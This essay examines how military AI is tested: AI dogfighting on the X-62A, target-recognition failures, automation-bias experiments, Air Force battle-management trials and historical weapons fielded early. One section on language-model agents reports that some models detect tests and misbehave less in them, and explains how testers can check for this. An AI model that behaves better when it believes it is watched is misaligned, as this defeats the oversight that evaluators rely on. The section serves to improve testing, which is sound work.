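The US Air Force has used a fighter jet to take real AI software through several of the stages in the invented munition plan. In 2019 the Pentagon's research agency, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), began its Air Combat Evolution programme, which used close-range dogfights to test AI. Contractors trained AI agents, programs that decide how the aircraft manoeuvres. In August 2020 the agents fought one another in simulated F-16s, and the winner then beat an experienced F-16 pilot in a simulator. Two years later the programme moved to the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 modified to imitate the handling of other aircraft.

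### From simulated dogfights to real ones

Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World*, a developer's account, describes agents that learned by trial and error in millions of simulated dogfights a day against increasingly strong opponents. It reports that to qualify for live flight, an agent had to shoot down its opponent in more than 90% of the fights it began as the attacker and lose fewer than 10% of those it began as the defender. Engineers also scored how smoothly the agent flew and how accurately it aimed, then tested it on real aircraft hardware before any flight.

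In December 2022, AI agents from four developers flew the X-62A. AFRL, the Air Force's research laboratory, counts 12 AI test flights that month, including some by its own agents. The aircraft was real, but the enemies and weapons were simulated. DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports no major problems. It mentions "some differences" from the simulated results but does not list them. DARPA had planned to fly a smaller aircraft first, but skipped that stage and saved a year or more.

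Skipping a stage was less risky because the X-62A protects its crew from bad software. The Air Current, an aviation publication, describes a safety system from the late 1990s that monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft nears a limit, the system disconnects the experimental software, steadies the aircraft and hands control to a safety pilot. Bill Gray, chief test pilot at the Air Force Test Pilot School, called the agents "completely unproven robots" but rated every test as no riskier than an ordinary F-16 flight.

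By September 2023 an AI agent was dogfighting a crewed F-16 over California. The testers started with defensive manoeuvres and moved on to nose-to-nose attacks, in which the jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour. In *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, Kohler (2024) reports for the Air Force that the safety pilots never had to switch the agent off during the dogfights. The school's commandant, James Valpiani, told The Debrief that the agents had broken none of the training rules. Kohler's statement covers only the pilots' interventions, not whether or how often the automatic system took over.

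Officials withheld the ratio of wins to losses in the dogfights for reasons of national security, according to Breaking Defense's *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* (2024). The programme manager, Ryan Hefron, said that asking who won did not capture the nuance of the testing. That is reasonable for a programme meant to test whether learned software can fly a fighter safely. But without a published comparison between the agent and a human pilot, the trials give the public evidence of safe flying and almost no evidence of combat skill.

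The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights, sometimes revising the flight control software within a day. This approach works well for developing an agent but makes its reliability hard to measure, because no single version completes many flights. Even if all 21 flights had used identical software and none had failed, the zero-failure rule would establish only that reliability was at least about 87% per flight, at 95% confidence.

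Shield AI describes one difference between the real flights and the simulations. Its agent closed in too aggressively for a gunshot, which made live engagements difficult. The pilots noticed this because they were there, and they suggested a rule that tied closing speed to distance. Engineers added the rule to the training, and later flights went better. A count of simulated kills would not have exposed the fault and might even have rewarded it.

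In April 2024 Valpiani said that no pathway existed for certifying an aircraft to fly under the control of machine learning. The programme had gathered evidence that such software could fly a fighter under close supervision, but the Air Force had no accepted way to certify an aircraft based on that evidence.

### Live sensors and uncrewed aircraft

A test pilot's paper, *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), objected that the X-62A had flown only air-to-air missions, without real-world sensors, contested conditions or uncooperative enemies. Later tests have addressed some of these limitations.

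In a 2025 project called Have Remy, students at the Test Pilot School and engineers from Lockheed Martin trained dozens of agents to dodge missiles. They randomly varied the conditions in simple simulations, hoping that real flight would fall within the range the agents had practised. The best agents moved on to more detailed simulators. Aerospace America reports that at least five were used in about half a dozen live flights that autumn. Each run ended when the agent escaped a simulated missile, was hit or exceeded a safety limit.

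Most of the manoeuvres were what pilots expected, but one agent turned left by banking right and pushing the nose over, and the crew floated out of their seats. The participants concluded that the agents had moved successfully from simulation to flight. They did not judge the agents by the number of missiles dodged, because some scenarios offered no escape. Comparing each agent's live and simulated results in the same scenario would have avoided this problem. The software kept changing in this trial too. The Aviationist (2026) quotes Lockheed Martin as saying that its engineers tested updates "in hours" and sent them to the aircraft in the field.

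The missing sensor data came in April 2026, in a project called HAVE HEAT, when an agent used live readings from an infrared pod to steer the X-62A to intercept a real T-38 jet trainer. DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts* (2026) reports 27 intercepts in eight flights but not the number of attempts. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) describes the intercepts as successful. If every attempt succeeded, and intercepts on the same flight were independent, 27 successes would show a reliability of a little under 90% at 95% confidence. The Air Force's account, Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, mentions no jamming, decoys or attempt by the T-38 to escape, so the objection about uncooperative enemies still stands.

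The Air Force is also testing Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets meant to fly alongside crewed fighters. Stassis (2026) reports in *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* that several of them flew in formation in November 2026 and carried out tactics for fighting beyond visual range. One type, the YFQ-44A, has fired an air-to-air missile. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, testers first had the jet carry inert missiles to check its handling, then confirmed in simulation that it carried out an operator's commands exactly. A second type, the YFQ-42A, fired a missile from its internal weapons bay in a test reported on 1 December, according to Stassis (2026) in *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition*.

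Both missiles flew at a "digital target" that existed only as data. The shots tested weapon release and the links between operator, aircraft and missile. They could not test whether the aircraft would pick out the right object in a crowded sky, and the Air Force gives no accuracy result. It states that only a human operator decides to release a weapon, while the aircraft carries out the firing sequence by itself within limits the pilot defines.

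One of the prototypes, a YFQ-42, crashed in April 2026. Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* reports that the manufacturer's president blamed a glitch in a newly designed autopilot. An autopilot keeps the aircraft flying and has no part in choosing targets, so a simulator trial of tactics could easily have missed the fault. An uncrewed jet also has no safety pilot to take over.

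### A recogniser that was confidently wrong

The testers supplied the target in all these flights. Finding a target among other objects is a different skill, and the Defense One article *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports that in 2021 Air Force Major General Daniel Simpson described an experimental target-recognition program that failed badly at it. The program did well on data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile from a particular angle. When the angle changed, it was right only about 25% of the time.

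The program's estimate of its accuracy was 90%, but it was right about 25% of the time. This gap weakens two common safeguards. Requiring a higher confidence score removes few false alarms when wrong labels also have high scores, and an officer who sees "90%" beside a target has less reason to look again. Slashdot's *An Experimental Target-Recognition AI Mistakenly Thought It Was Succeeding* (2021) reproduces remarks in which Simpson was more worried by the false confidence than by the low accuracy, and blamed the training data.

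This was one official's anecdote about one program, and the official did not say how many images were used or what share showed real targets. Recognition models have also improved greatly since 2021, so the 25% does not indicate how a current system would score. But later data also show accuracy falling in difficult conditions. According to 2024 Pentagon data cited by Military Times, Project Maven's imagery software was roughly 60% accurate overall and below 30% in conditions such as bad weather.

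Weather, camouflage, decoys and adversarial patches (printed patterns designed to mislead a model) can all cause failures of this kind, but they need different tests. How often it rains doesn't depend on whether rain confuses the software, so a team can film the same vehicles on wet and dry days and weight the results by the local climate. An enemy chooses camouflage and decoys because they work, so the worst result is more useful than an average over many patterns. Patches also need a field trial, because a patch that defeats a model in edited pictures may fail when a drone films a printed copy through dust from half a kilometre away.

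Testers learn most by photographing the same vehicle with and without a change such as netting. Suppose they photograph 200 tanks in the open and again under netting, and the model recognises 180 in the open and 120 under netting. The total fell by 60, but the paired photographs might show that the model missed 70 tanks it had recognised in the open and recognised ten it had missed. It may have recognised those ten because it learned to treat netting itself as a sign of a tank. If so, it will also label a farmer's netted hay trailer as a tank. A trial that put netting only on tanks would measure the lost recall without revealing this danger to civilians.

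### How people use a machine's advice

When software makes such a mistake, the usual safeguard is a person who can reject the recommendation. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how readily people change their minds on a machine's advice. About 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or to an adversary. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person had seven or ten seconds to judge each of ten aircraft whose features were partly or wholly hidden. In most rounds, the participant then saw a recommendation and could switch answers. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice came from an AI or a human analyst, whether the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested, and whether the advice was correct.

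People switched their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. Because there were two possible answers and the advice was correct at random half the time, the adviser would contradict the participant in about half of those rounds. If people switched only when contradicted, they switched in nearly half of the rounds where the adviser disagreed with them.

Among people who received the AI's advice, the predicted chance of switching was 20% for those with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as wariness among novices, overconfidence among people who know a little, and better judgement among people who know more. The 16% figure is the least certain because few participants were near the top of the scale, and only 25 answered both knowledge questions fully correctly.

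People also switched more often in the harder rounds, by about 3.5 percentage points when the adviser was an AI. This is a problem for anyone relying on human review, because blurred or half-hidden vehicles are difficult for the software too. Describing the AI as extensively tested had a small effect, increasing switching by 1.7 points, even though the "tested" adviser was no more accurate than the other one. Certification could similarly lead operators to check less carefully because someone has approved the system.

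The experiment cannot show how many wrong decisions automation bias causes, because it mainly measures how often participants switched their answers, and switching is good when the advice is right. The participants were members of the public who averaged 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, so many had little reason to trust their first answer. Horowitz and Kahn defend the choice by noting that fairly junior personnel would do this kind of identification, and that nothing suggests they would approach it differently. But trained crews who know the aircraft would probably keep their first answer more often. On the other hand, the participants gave an answer before they saw any advice, while an officer whose screen opens with the software's recommendation never forms that independent view.

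*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) warns that people may favour a system's output even when other information contradicts it. An officer who sees a tractor in the second camera view and still approves the strike has a problem that extra time won't solve, unlike one who never opens that view and needs more time or a better screen. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* goes further, arguing that the real risks come from how people use and over-rely on military AI, and that it is a myth that they lie mainly in the technology. The 2021 recogniser counts against such a sharp division between use and technology, because its user would have been relying on a wrong score.

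### Attack plans in the DASH trials

In 2025 the Air Force ran a series of trials called DASH, in which software proposed courses of action to officers managing a simulated battle. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* reports that in the second trial, two companies' programs each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. It describes the software, which had been in development for only two weeks, as on par with people in accuracy. In one case 70% of the recommendations were valid, and a single adjustment to the algorithm would have raised this above 90%.

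Some of the plans would not have worked. An officer who discussed the results told Breaking Defense (2025) that the errors were subtle, such as a choice of sensor that did not suit the weather. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* gives his example of a weapon with an infrared seeker matched to a target under cloud. A reviewer would have to know both the seeker and the forecast to catch this. If 70% of 6,000 plans were valid, 1,800 were not, and an officer would need 100 hours to check them all at one minute each. In practice officers would look at a handful. The published figures do not give the validity of the few plans officers would see, which matters far more than the average.

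In the third trial, six companies and an Air Force team brought tools to Las Vegas, where American, Canadian and British operators used them in a simulated coalition battle. Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, reports that the best tools produced plans in under a minute, and that 97% of those plans were viable and tactically valid. People working without the tools took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their options were viable.

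The gap is large enough that some of it is probably real, but the comparison favors the software because it sets the best tool against typical people. If all seven tools had a true validity of 90% and judges scored 30 plans from each, the best score would average about 97% by luck alone. Henley does not report the number of plans, the average across the teams, who judged the plans, or whether the judges knew which ones came from a machine. Weather, which caused the errors in the earlier trial, was mostly outside the simulation, and staff introduced its effects by hand, for example by closing an airfield.

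Colonel John Ohlund, who led the work, said his team observed no hallucinations. Breaking Defense (2026) called this a stark contrast with the subtle errors in other recent Air Force tests. The result is reassuring only if the team examined hundreds of plans. One American participant described some of the outputs as "about 80% solutions" that the operators could build on. Her remark is hard to compare with the 97% figure, since a viable plan can still need work.

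### Whether human approval lowers the error rate

Review makes the approved recommendations more accurate than the full set only if the reviewer rejects a larger share of the wrong ones than of the right ones. The table shows what three invented reviewers would approve if software made 1,000 recommendations, 100 of them wrong.

| Reviewer rejects | Wrong recommendations approved | Right recommendations approved | Share of approvals that are wrong |
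|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of wrong ones, 5% of right ones | 50 | 855 | 5.5% |
| 10% of wrong ones, 5% of right ones | 90 | 855 | 9.5% |
| 10% of both | 90 | 810 | 10% |

The third reviewer appears diligent, having rejected 100 recommendations, but has not made the approved list more accurate. How often officers overrule the software is therefore a poor measure of whether they make it safer. Testers need separate rejection rates for correct and wrong recommendations, so they have to know which recommendations were wrong.

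Neither experiment provides these rates for a real targeting system. Horowitz and Kahn controlled whether the advice was right, which is the harder part of the design, but their main results do not separate switches to a right answer from switches to a wrong one. Henley compares people alone with machines alone and gives no figure for machine plans after human review, although the Air Force says it intends to use such review. A trial to fill this gap would give the same problems to three groups: people working alone, software working alone, and people reviewing software output that contains some planted errors. It would score the final decisions and record how long each took.

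Human approval might reduce errors considerably in such a trial. Checking a plan is often easier than writing one, so people who produce viable plans only 48% of the time may still be good at noticing when a plan relies on a weapon that cannot see through cloud. The automation-bias results suggest that the benefit would shrink when the images are poor and time is short. At present, any specific figure for how much human approval reduces the error rate is a guess.

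### Language-model agents in a sandbox

Ohlund's team remained wary of language models that lack training in military jargon. Agents built on language models can also behave differently from run to run. Valpiani told Prince, in an interview in *The AI Test Force*, that testers of machine learning in aviation can give an algorithm the same request twice and "potentially get two completely different outcomes". Language models vary partly by design, since the software normally draws each word at random from a weighted list. Engineers can make it always choose the most likely word, but small rounding differences between computers may still change the answer.

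A single score doesn't show whether an agent fails consistently in certain scenarios or unpredictably in all of them. Suppose testers run two agents once through 100 scenarios in a sandbox, an isolated environment where their actions have no outside effect, and each gets 90 right. The first agent always fails in the same ten scenarios, while the second has a 10% chance of failing in each of the 100. If the testers run every scenario ten times, the first agent will get all ten runs right in 90 scenarios, but the second will do so in only about 35. A commander could keep the first agent away from the conditions it handles badly, but no such restriction would make the second one safe. Testers therefore need to repeat scenarios with these agents as well as try new ones.

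Long tasks magnify small differences between runs. If errors are independent, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 20-step task without an error only 82% of the time.

Some models also behave differently when they detect a test. In 2025 AI companies and outside evaluators reported that advanced language models could often distinguish tests from ordinary use. Some models wrote in their reasoning that a scenario looked like a test, and they misbehaved less in those runs. A model trained on many tests may have learned to respond differently to their typical features, without any intention to deceive. Military sandboxes have many such features, including invented country names, tidy maps and message traffic with no irrelevant messages.

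Suppose an agent proposes a strike outside the permitted area in one of every 100 scenarios that it treats as real, and never in those that it treats as tests. If it treats 90% of the sandbox scenarios as tests, testers will see an error rate of about 1 in 1,000. The rate in operations could be ten times higher. Running more scenarios of the same kind does not help, because it only gives a more precise estimate of the error rate in the sandbox. The statistical rules assume that the system behaves the same way whether or not anyone is testing it. That assumption is safe for a valve or a frozen image classifier, but testers have to check it for these agents.

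Testers can check a sandbox result by running matched scenarios with more and fewer signs of a test. If errors become more common as the signs disappear, the original result was too favourable. A model that never mentions a test may still have responded to the signs, so testers should compare what it does as well as what it writes. They can also feed the agent live intelligence, which contains few signs of a test, and send its outputs only to evaluators, who compare its proposals with what later proves to be true. This works best for single recommendations. If the agent requests another drone pass, no drone flies, so the agent doesn't receive the information it would have had in an operation and the rest of its plan goes untested.

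## What happened when weapons were fielded before testing was finished

Long before AI, armed forces took weapons to war, or bought them by the hundred, before testing was finished. The best-known cases show how the people responsible for a weapon can miss a fault and how long it can stay hidden. We cannot use them to estimate how often early fielding goes wrong, because historians write about torpedoes that failed to explode and hardly ever about radios that were fielded half-tested and worked.

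### The Mark 14 torpedo

The US Navy entered the Second World War with the Mark 14, a submarine torpedo with a secret magnetic exploder that was meant to explode beneath a ship's keel. The Bureau of Ordnance designed, built and tested the navy's torpedoes itself. It had tested the exploder with a live warhead against a real target only twice, in 1926, and one of the torpedoes passed under the target without exploding. A torpedo cost about $10,000, a large sum during the Depression, so the bureau relied on practice shots with dummy warheads.

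The Mark 14 torpedo ran about ten feet too deep. Practice shots had not revealed this, partly because the dummy warheads were lighter than real ones. The magnetic exploder often went off too early or not at all. The backup contact exploder tended to jam when the torpedo hit a ship squarely, so the best-aimed shots were the most likely to fail. These faults made one another harder to find, since a torpedo that passed under a ship never tested its contact exploder. Submarine captains complained from the first months of the war, but the Navy's Bureau of Ordnance blamed their aim.

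In June 1942 Rear Admiral Charles Lockwood had a submarine fire torpedoes through a fishing net off Western Australia and measured how deep the holes were. The Navy's Bureau of Ordnance accepted that August that the torpedoes ran too deep. Admiral Chester Nimitz ordered his submarines to switch off the magnetic exploder in June 1943. A month later the submarine *Tinosa* stopped a Japanese factory ship, then hit it with one dud after another. Lockwood's staff fired torpedoes at a Hawaiian cliff and dropped warheads from a crane. They found that the contact exploder failed in about seven of ten square hits, and fixed it with a lighter firing pin. Reliable torpedoes reached the submarines that autumn, some 21 months after Pearl Harbor.

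Nobody knows how many ships escaped in the meantime. The tests that exposed the faults were cheap, and the bureau could have run them in peacetime.

### The Sergeant York and the Bradley

In the early 1980s the US Army wanted an armoured gun to protect its tanks from helicopters and low-flying aircraft. Its Sergeant York gun combined an old tank chassis, two 40 mm guns and a radar adapted from the F-16 fighter. The gun's computer, a forerunner of today's targeting software, classified radar contacts and ranked them for the gunner. To save time, the army chose existing parts and approved production in 1982, while engineers were still developing the gun. According to a much-repeated account, the turret swung towards a stand full of visiting officers during a demonstration that year.

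The Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun combined familiar parts in a new way, and its radar had trouble separating hovering helicopters from the ground behind them. In 1985, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger made further purchases depend on operational tests overseen by DOT&E, the Pentagon's new testing office. The gun did poorly and he cancelled it, after the army had spent about $1.8 billion but before any soldier had relied on it in war.

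The Bradley, an armoured vehicle that carries infantry, was already in service when a dispute began over how to test it. James Burton, an Air Force colonel at the Pentagon, wanted testers to fire real anti-tank weapons at Bradleys loaded with fuel and ammunition, as they would be in battle. The army preferred computer models and tests of separate parts. Its argument was reasonable, since the Bradley was not designed to survive a heavy anti-tank missile and a full test would wreck an expensive vehicle to confirm this. But the models could not show how fire would spread through a loaded vehicle, or whether moving the ammunition would save the crew.

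The army eventually ran the tests, then added armour and rearranged what the vehicle carried. The Project On Government Oversight, an advocacy group that favours strict testing, argues in *Congressional Watchdog Confirms Weapon-Testing Benefits* that these changes saved American lives. Its *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk* traces the 1986 law on live-fire testing to the unrealistic earlier tests. The army had to refit vehicles it had already bought, which it would have avoided by testing them sooner.

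### Missile defence and the F-35

In December 2002 President George W. Bush ordered the military to begin operating a defence against long-range missiles by 2004. The system, Ground-based Midcourse Defense, launches a rocket carrying a "kill vehicle" that must find a warhead in space and collide with it. Prototypes had succeeded in five of eight attempts, in scripted tests that used a substitute for the final booster rocket. The military lowered the first operational interceptor into its Alaskan silo in July 2004, before that version had tried to intercept anything. In the next two tests, in December 2004 and February 2005, the interceptor failed to launch. The operational version first hit a target in September 2006.

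The military then did much the same with a newer kill vehicle. It began installing the new design in 2008, and the design failed both its intercept tests in 2010. By the time the design hit a target, in June 2014, about ten of the 30 interceptors carried it. Government auditors estimated that year that demonstrating and repairing it would cost nearly $2 billion, up from an original $236 million.

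Supporters of early fielding had a reasonable case, because North Korea was developing missiles, the United States had no other defence against them, and an interceptor in a silo harms nobody. But a president who relies on a defence that does not work might take a greater risk in a crisis. No enemy has ever fired a missile at the system, so only tests could reveal its faults, and the military had postponed the tests.

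The Department of Defense began ordering F-35 fighters under low-rate production in 2007, soon after the first test flight, expecting to find most problems through computer design and simulation. Flight tests instead revealed structural cracks and software faults in aircraft already being built. In 2012 Frank Kendall, then the department's acting acquisition chief, called the decision to start production so early "acquisition malpractice". Estimates of the cost of refitting early aircraft reached about $1.7 billion.

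In early 2012 the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation warned that the test ranges could not imitate the electronic threats the F-35 would face. The Government Accountability Office's *DOD Operational Testing* (2015) links hundreds of millions of dollars in extra costs to settling the dispute over the ranges. American F-35s bombed a target in Afghanistan in September 2018, about three months before the initial operational test began. The test did not end until 2023, largely because a simulator for the most dangerous threats was years late. When the Defense Department approved full-rate production in March 2024, the factory had already delivered nearly 1,000 aircraft.

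Unlike the Sergeant York, the F-35 became a capable aircraft that many countries wanted. But by 2024, the full-production review could do little to stop the program.

### Replicator and the drone boats

In August 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap uncrewed aircraft, boats and other systems within two years to offset China's larger numbers. Bajak (2023), in *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy*, expected the plan to force early decisions about which AI was trustworthy enough to deploy, including in weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026), the department obtained $200 million for it in fiscal year 2024 and requested $500 million for 2025, but had fielded only hundreds of systems by the deadline. A former programme director said "thousands more" were on contract (DefenseScoop,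 2025).

DroneXL's *Pentagon AI drone program faces major setbacks* (2025) relays a Wall Street Journal report that several drones chosen for the Pentagon's Replicator programme failed repeatedly in tests. People familiar with the programme told the Journal that three of the dozen or so systems were unfinished, or existed only as a concept, when officials selected them. They also said that the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that ran the programme, had not rigorously tested the vehicles and software before buying them. At a demonstration in California in August 2025, software on several boats misidentified objects or failed to identify them. Some participants called the exercise a success and regarded mishaps as a normal part of moving fast. The Pentagon told *The Washington Times* (2025) that it had moved the whole portfolio to a new group under Special Operations Command.

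Jeans, writing for Reuters, reported other failures that year. During a July test off California, one drone boat stalled and another struck it, leapt over its deck and crashed back into the water. Weeks earlier, a drone boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat, throwing the captain into the sea. A person with direct knowledge blamed software failures and human error, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and outside companies' autonomy software. The Defense Innovation Unit paused a software contract worth nearly $20 million. By then the navy had committed at least $160 million to one of the boatbuilders, which was producing dozens of boats a month. As with the Sergeant York, the buyers had trouble getting separately developed parts to work together after committing to production.

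In May 2025 the navy tried to launch 30 drone boats running Anduril's software. Many of them rejected their instructions and went idle, and crews spent the night towing them to shore. In a follow-up report, four sailors warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless the software was corrected, according to the Journal account quoted in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?* The navy said the exercise had been handled safely. That August, an Anduril interceptor drone crashed in Oregon and started a 22-acre fire, according to The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*.

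Two of Anduril's Altius drones then crashed in Air Force tests in November. Reuters' *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes* reports that the Pentagon announced a further Altius purchase, worth up to $50 million, on the day of one of the tests. The purchase may be more defensible than its timing suggests, because the contract was partly for testing and training. Anduril called the crashes isolated examples among hundreds of tests and said that Altius had flown more than 2,000 hours. Its chief executive told Semafor that established contractors were trying to undermine the company.

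Trials are meant to produce failures, and none of these reports describes a weapon attacking the wrong object. The reports also give no failure rates. Two crashes would be alarming in 20 flights but might be quite good in 2,000, and Reuters could not find out how many Altius flights had failed. The navy could also see almost all of these failures as they happened, because a stopped or overturned boat is obvious. The Journal's long account has only one line on misidentification, the failure most relevant to targeting.

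### The vehicles rushed to Iraq

Delays in fielding equipment can also lead to deaths. Roadside bombs killed more American troops in Iraq than any other weapon, and many of the victims were riding in Humvees, whose flat bottoms caught the blast. In February 2005 Marine commanders urgently requested 1,169 mine-resistant vehicles, known as MRAPs. Headquarters chose to add armour to Humvees instead. Defense Secretary Robert Gates did not make MRAPs the department's highest acquisition priority until May 2007.

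The department then bought several designs at once, shipped them before finishing the usual tests, and improved them as complaints arrived. It eventually spent more than $40 billion on about 27,000 vehicles. Officials credited them with saving thousands of lives. The economists Chris Rohlfs and Ryan Sullivan disputed this in 2012, after finding that MRAPs reduced deaths no more than medium-armoured vehicles that cost much less. The department rejected their analysis. The exact benefit is uncertain, but a V-shaped hull deflects a blast, and some of the troops who died between 2005 and 2007 would very probably have survived in an MRAP.

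The MRAP programme ran its most important test before fielding the vehicles. Testers blew up samples to check that the hulls protected the people inside, and the department put off much of the other testing. Southern African armies had used similar hulls since the 1970s, so engineers knew roughly what to expect. The problems that reached the troops were mostly obvious. The vehicles rolled over on bad roads and were too heavy for much of Afghanistan. Crews could report a rollover the same day, and the department ordered a lighter model in 2009.

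### Does testing cause delay?

Programme managers often blame testing for late weapons, and testers reply that they only find the faults. DOT&E's *Reasons Behind Program Delays* (2014) examined 115 programmes that had slipped by at least six months and sorted the causes, allowing several for each programme.

| Cause of delay | Programmes affected, out of 115 |
|---|---|
| Performance problems found in developmental or operational tests | 87 |
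| Funding, scheduling or management | 72 |
| Manufacturing, software development or integration | 61 |
| Trouble conducting the tests, such as missing targets or ships | 26 |

All 26 programmes that had trouble conducting tests also had at least one other cause of delay. Of the 87 programmes with performance problems, 38 showed them only in developmental tests, 17 only in operational tests and 32 in both. Those 17 are a good argument for operational testing, because their developmental tests had missed problems serious enough to cause delays.

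Earlier work supports this conclusion. DOT&E (2011) found that two-thirds of 41 delayed programmes had performance problems in developmental tests. According to ExecutiveGov, a separate assessment commissioned by the Pentagon's acquisition chief found that testing contributed to delays in only seven of 40 programmes and was never the main cause. Gilmore, then director of DOT&E, argued that earlier and more thorough tests might have exposed doomed army programmes while they were still cheap to cancel.

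DOT&E has an interest in this conclusion. It studied only late programmes, so it cannot show whether testing makes lateness more likely without punctual programmes for comparison. It also counted causes without measuring how many months each added. A broader count for fiscal year 2015 suggests that serious faults were at least common. DOT&E listed 48 programmes with significant problems in early testing, at a time when 134 programmes on its oversight list had planned or conducted operational tests over a three-year period.

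For its 2015 review, GAO, which is independent of the testing office, asked the services which of the 454 programmes that DOT&E oversaw between 2010 and 2014 had had serious disputes with the office. They named 42. GAO studied ten of the worst disputes and found that DOT&E had valid concerns in all ten, while only three had considerable effects on cost or schedule. In one, DOT&E wanted an uncrewed ship so testers could fire missiles at close range without endangering a crew, at an estimated extra cost of $320 million to $470 million. In another, a test of how an aircraft carrier withstands underwater explosions threatened to delay its deployment by up to six months.

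Testing does sometimes cause delay and expense, and the services also told GAO that DOT&E had at times asked for more than was necessary. But operational testing averaged only about 1% of acquisition costs across 78 programmes that DOT&E had assessed. These findings predate staff cuts at DOT&E, which GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) concluded have reduced the office's capacity for oversight.

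Much of the argument depends on what "delay" means. If a test finds a fault that takes engineers a year to repair, the programme would have delivered the weapon a year sooner without the test, but with the fault still in it. Whether the year was wasted depends on how much the fault mattered. A programme can also be formally delayed while the military continues to buy and use the weapon. The longest delay in the 2014 study, 15 years, was for the Patriot PAC-3, which missed some requirements in a 2002 test. The army postponed full-rate production but kept buying missiles, and used Patriot the next year in Iraq, where it shot down two friendly aircraft.

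GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (December 2025) calls testing the "canary in the coal mine" for programmes that began with unrealistic plans. It also criticises the department for often involving testers late, so that they find faults after the design is set. Finding faults that late helps troops understand a weapon's limits but does little to speed its delivery. GAO wanted testers involved from the start, repeated tests as the design develops, and regular feedback from users. It found these practices largely missing from the rules for the two acquisition routes that account for most weapons spending.

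The department fully accepted seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly accepted five and refused one. The navy refused the recommendation to require agreements on continuing advice from users, according to *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities*. GAO still lists the first recommendation, on giving testers a say in acquisition strategies, as open.

GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), published in July, places the main problem even earlier, in the choice of technology. Major programmes now expect to take just over 12 years on average to deliver a first capability. To go faster, the department has increasingly used a "middle tier" route, which allows five years to build prototypes or field a weapon. GAO found that 18 of the 40 programmes that entered this route between 2018 and 2025 began with immature technology, which usually means nobody had yet demonstrated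 a working prototype in realistic conditions. The F-15EX fighter, by contrast, began with mature technology and reached full-rate production within five years.

The F-15EX is an updated version of a jet from the 1970s, so the comparison is biased in its favour. Ambitious programmes start with less mature technology and also take longer, and GAO's figures cannot separate the delay caused by immature technology from the delay caused by ambition. But the figures cover nearly all of the department's most expensive unclassified programmes, so they are less open to the objection that someone picked the famous failures.

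GAO also found eight programmes that had postponed intermediate steps, such as operational testing or the full-production decision, without moving their promised delivery dates. Delays in development then leave less time for testing and repairs. Production problems can also delay testing. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon continues to struggle with key weapons development timelines* (2026) reports that they held up tests of a new version of the army's Dark Eagle missile, helping to push the second battery into fiscal year 2028.

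### Where AI targeting falls

The MRAPs that were rushed into the field used a known technology, their failures were easy to see, and the department could correct them fairly quickly. Each of the other weapons lacked at least one of these advantages.

| Weapon | Was the technology known? | Could users see a failure? | Was repair easy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark 14 torpedo | The exploder was new | They saw misses, but not the cause | Yes, once someone found each fault |
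| Sergeant York | The parts were; the combination was not | Yes, in trials | No; the army gave up |
| Bradley | Mostly | Only under enemy fire | Fairly, but older vehicles needed refits |
| Missile defence | No | Only in flight tests or a nuclear attack | No |
| F-35 | No | Many, over years of flying | No; refits were expensive |
| MRAP | Yes | Yes, usually at once | Fairly; a lighter model followed |
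| Drone boats | Partly | Yes, apart from misidentification | Not yet clear |
| AI that picks targets on land | In familiar conditions only | Often not | Quick to change, slow to retest |

Software for recognising vehicles is well established for clear photographs, but much less so for images taken from a small drone in an unfamiliar country, where the vehicles are under nets and the enemy is trying to fool the software. An army that combines a proven drone, a proven camera and a widely used model can still end up with a failed weapon like the Sergeant York.

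The bigger problem is that targeting mistakes are hard to detect. Submarine captains who fired the Mark 14 torpedo at least knew that the enemy ship was still afloat. A munition that destroys a tractor may record it as a tank, and often nobody can inspect the wreck. The people who know about the mistake are the victims and their neighbours, who have no easy way to report it to the army's testers. Even when an army learns of a wrongful strike, it can blame the operator rather than the weapon, much as the Bureau of Ordnance blamed the captains.

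Failures are easier to detect with some AI weapons. When a ship's defences fail to stop a missile, the crew knows within seconds. A munition that sends back pictures until impact lets reviewers check what it hit, although this helps only if someone reviews the pictures. The case for fielding these weapons early is considerably stronger than the case for fielding one that searches farmland out of radio contact.

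An army can send a corrected model to every drone in a day, so AI seems easier to repair than torpedoes or fighters. That speed is useful only if the army has found the fault and can check the correction, because an update can spread a new fault just as quickly.

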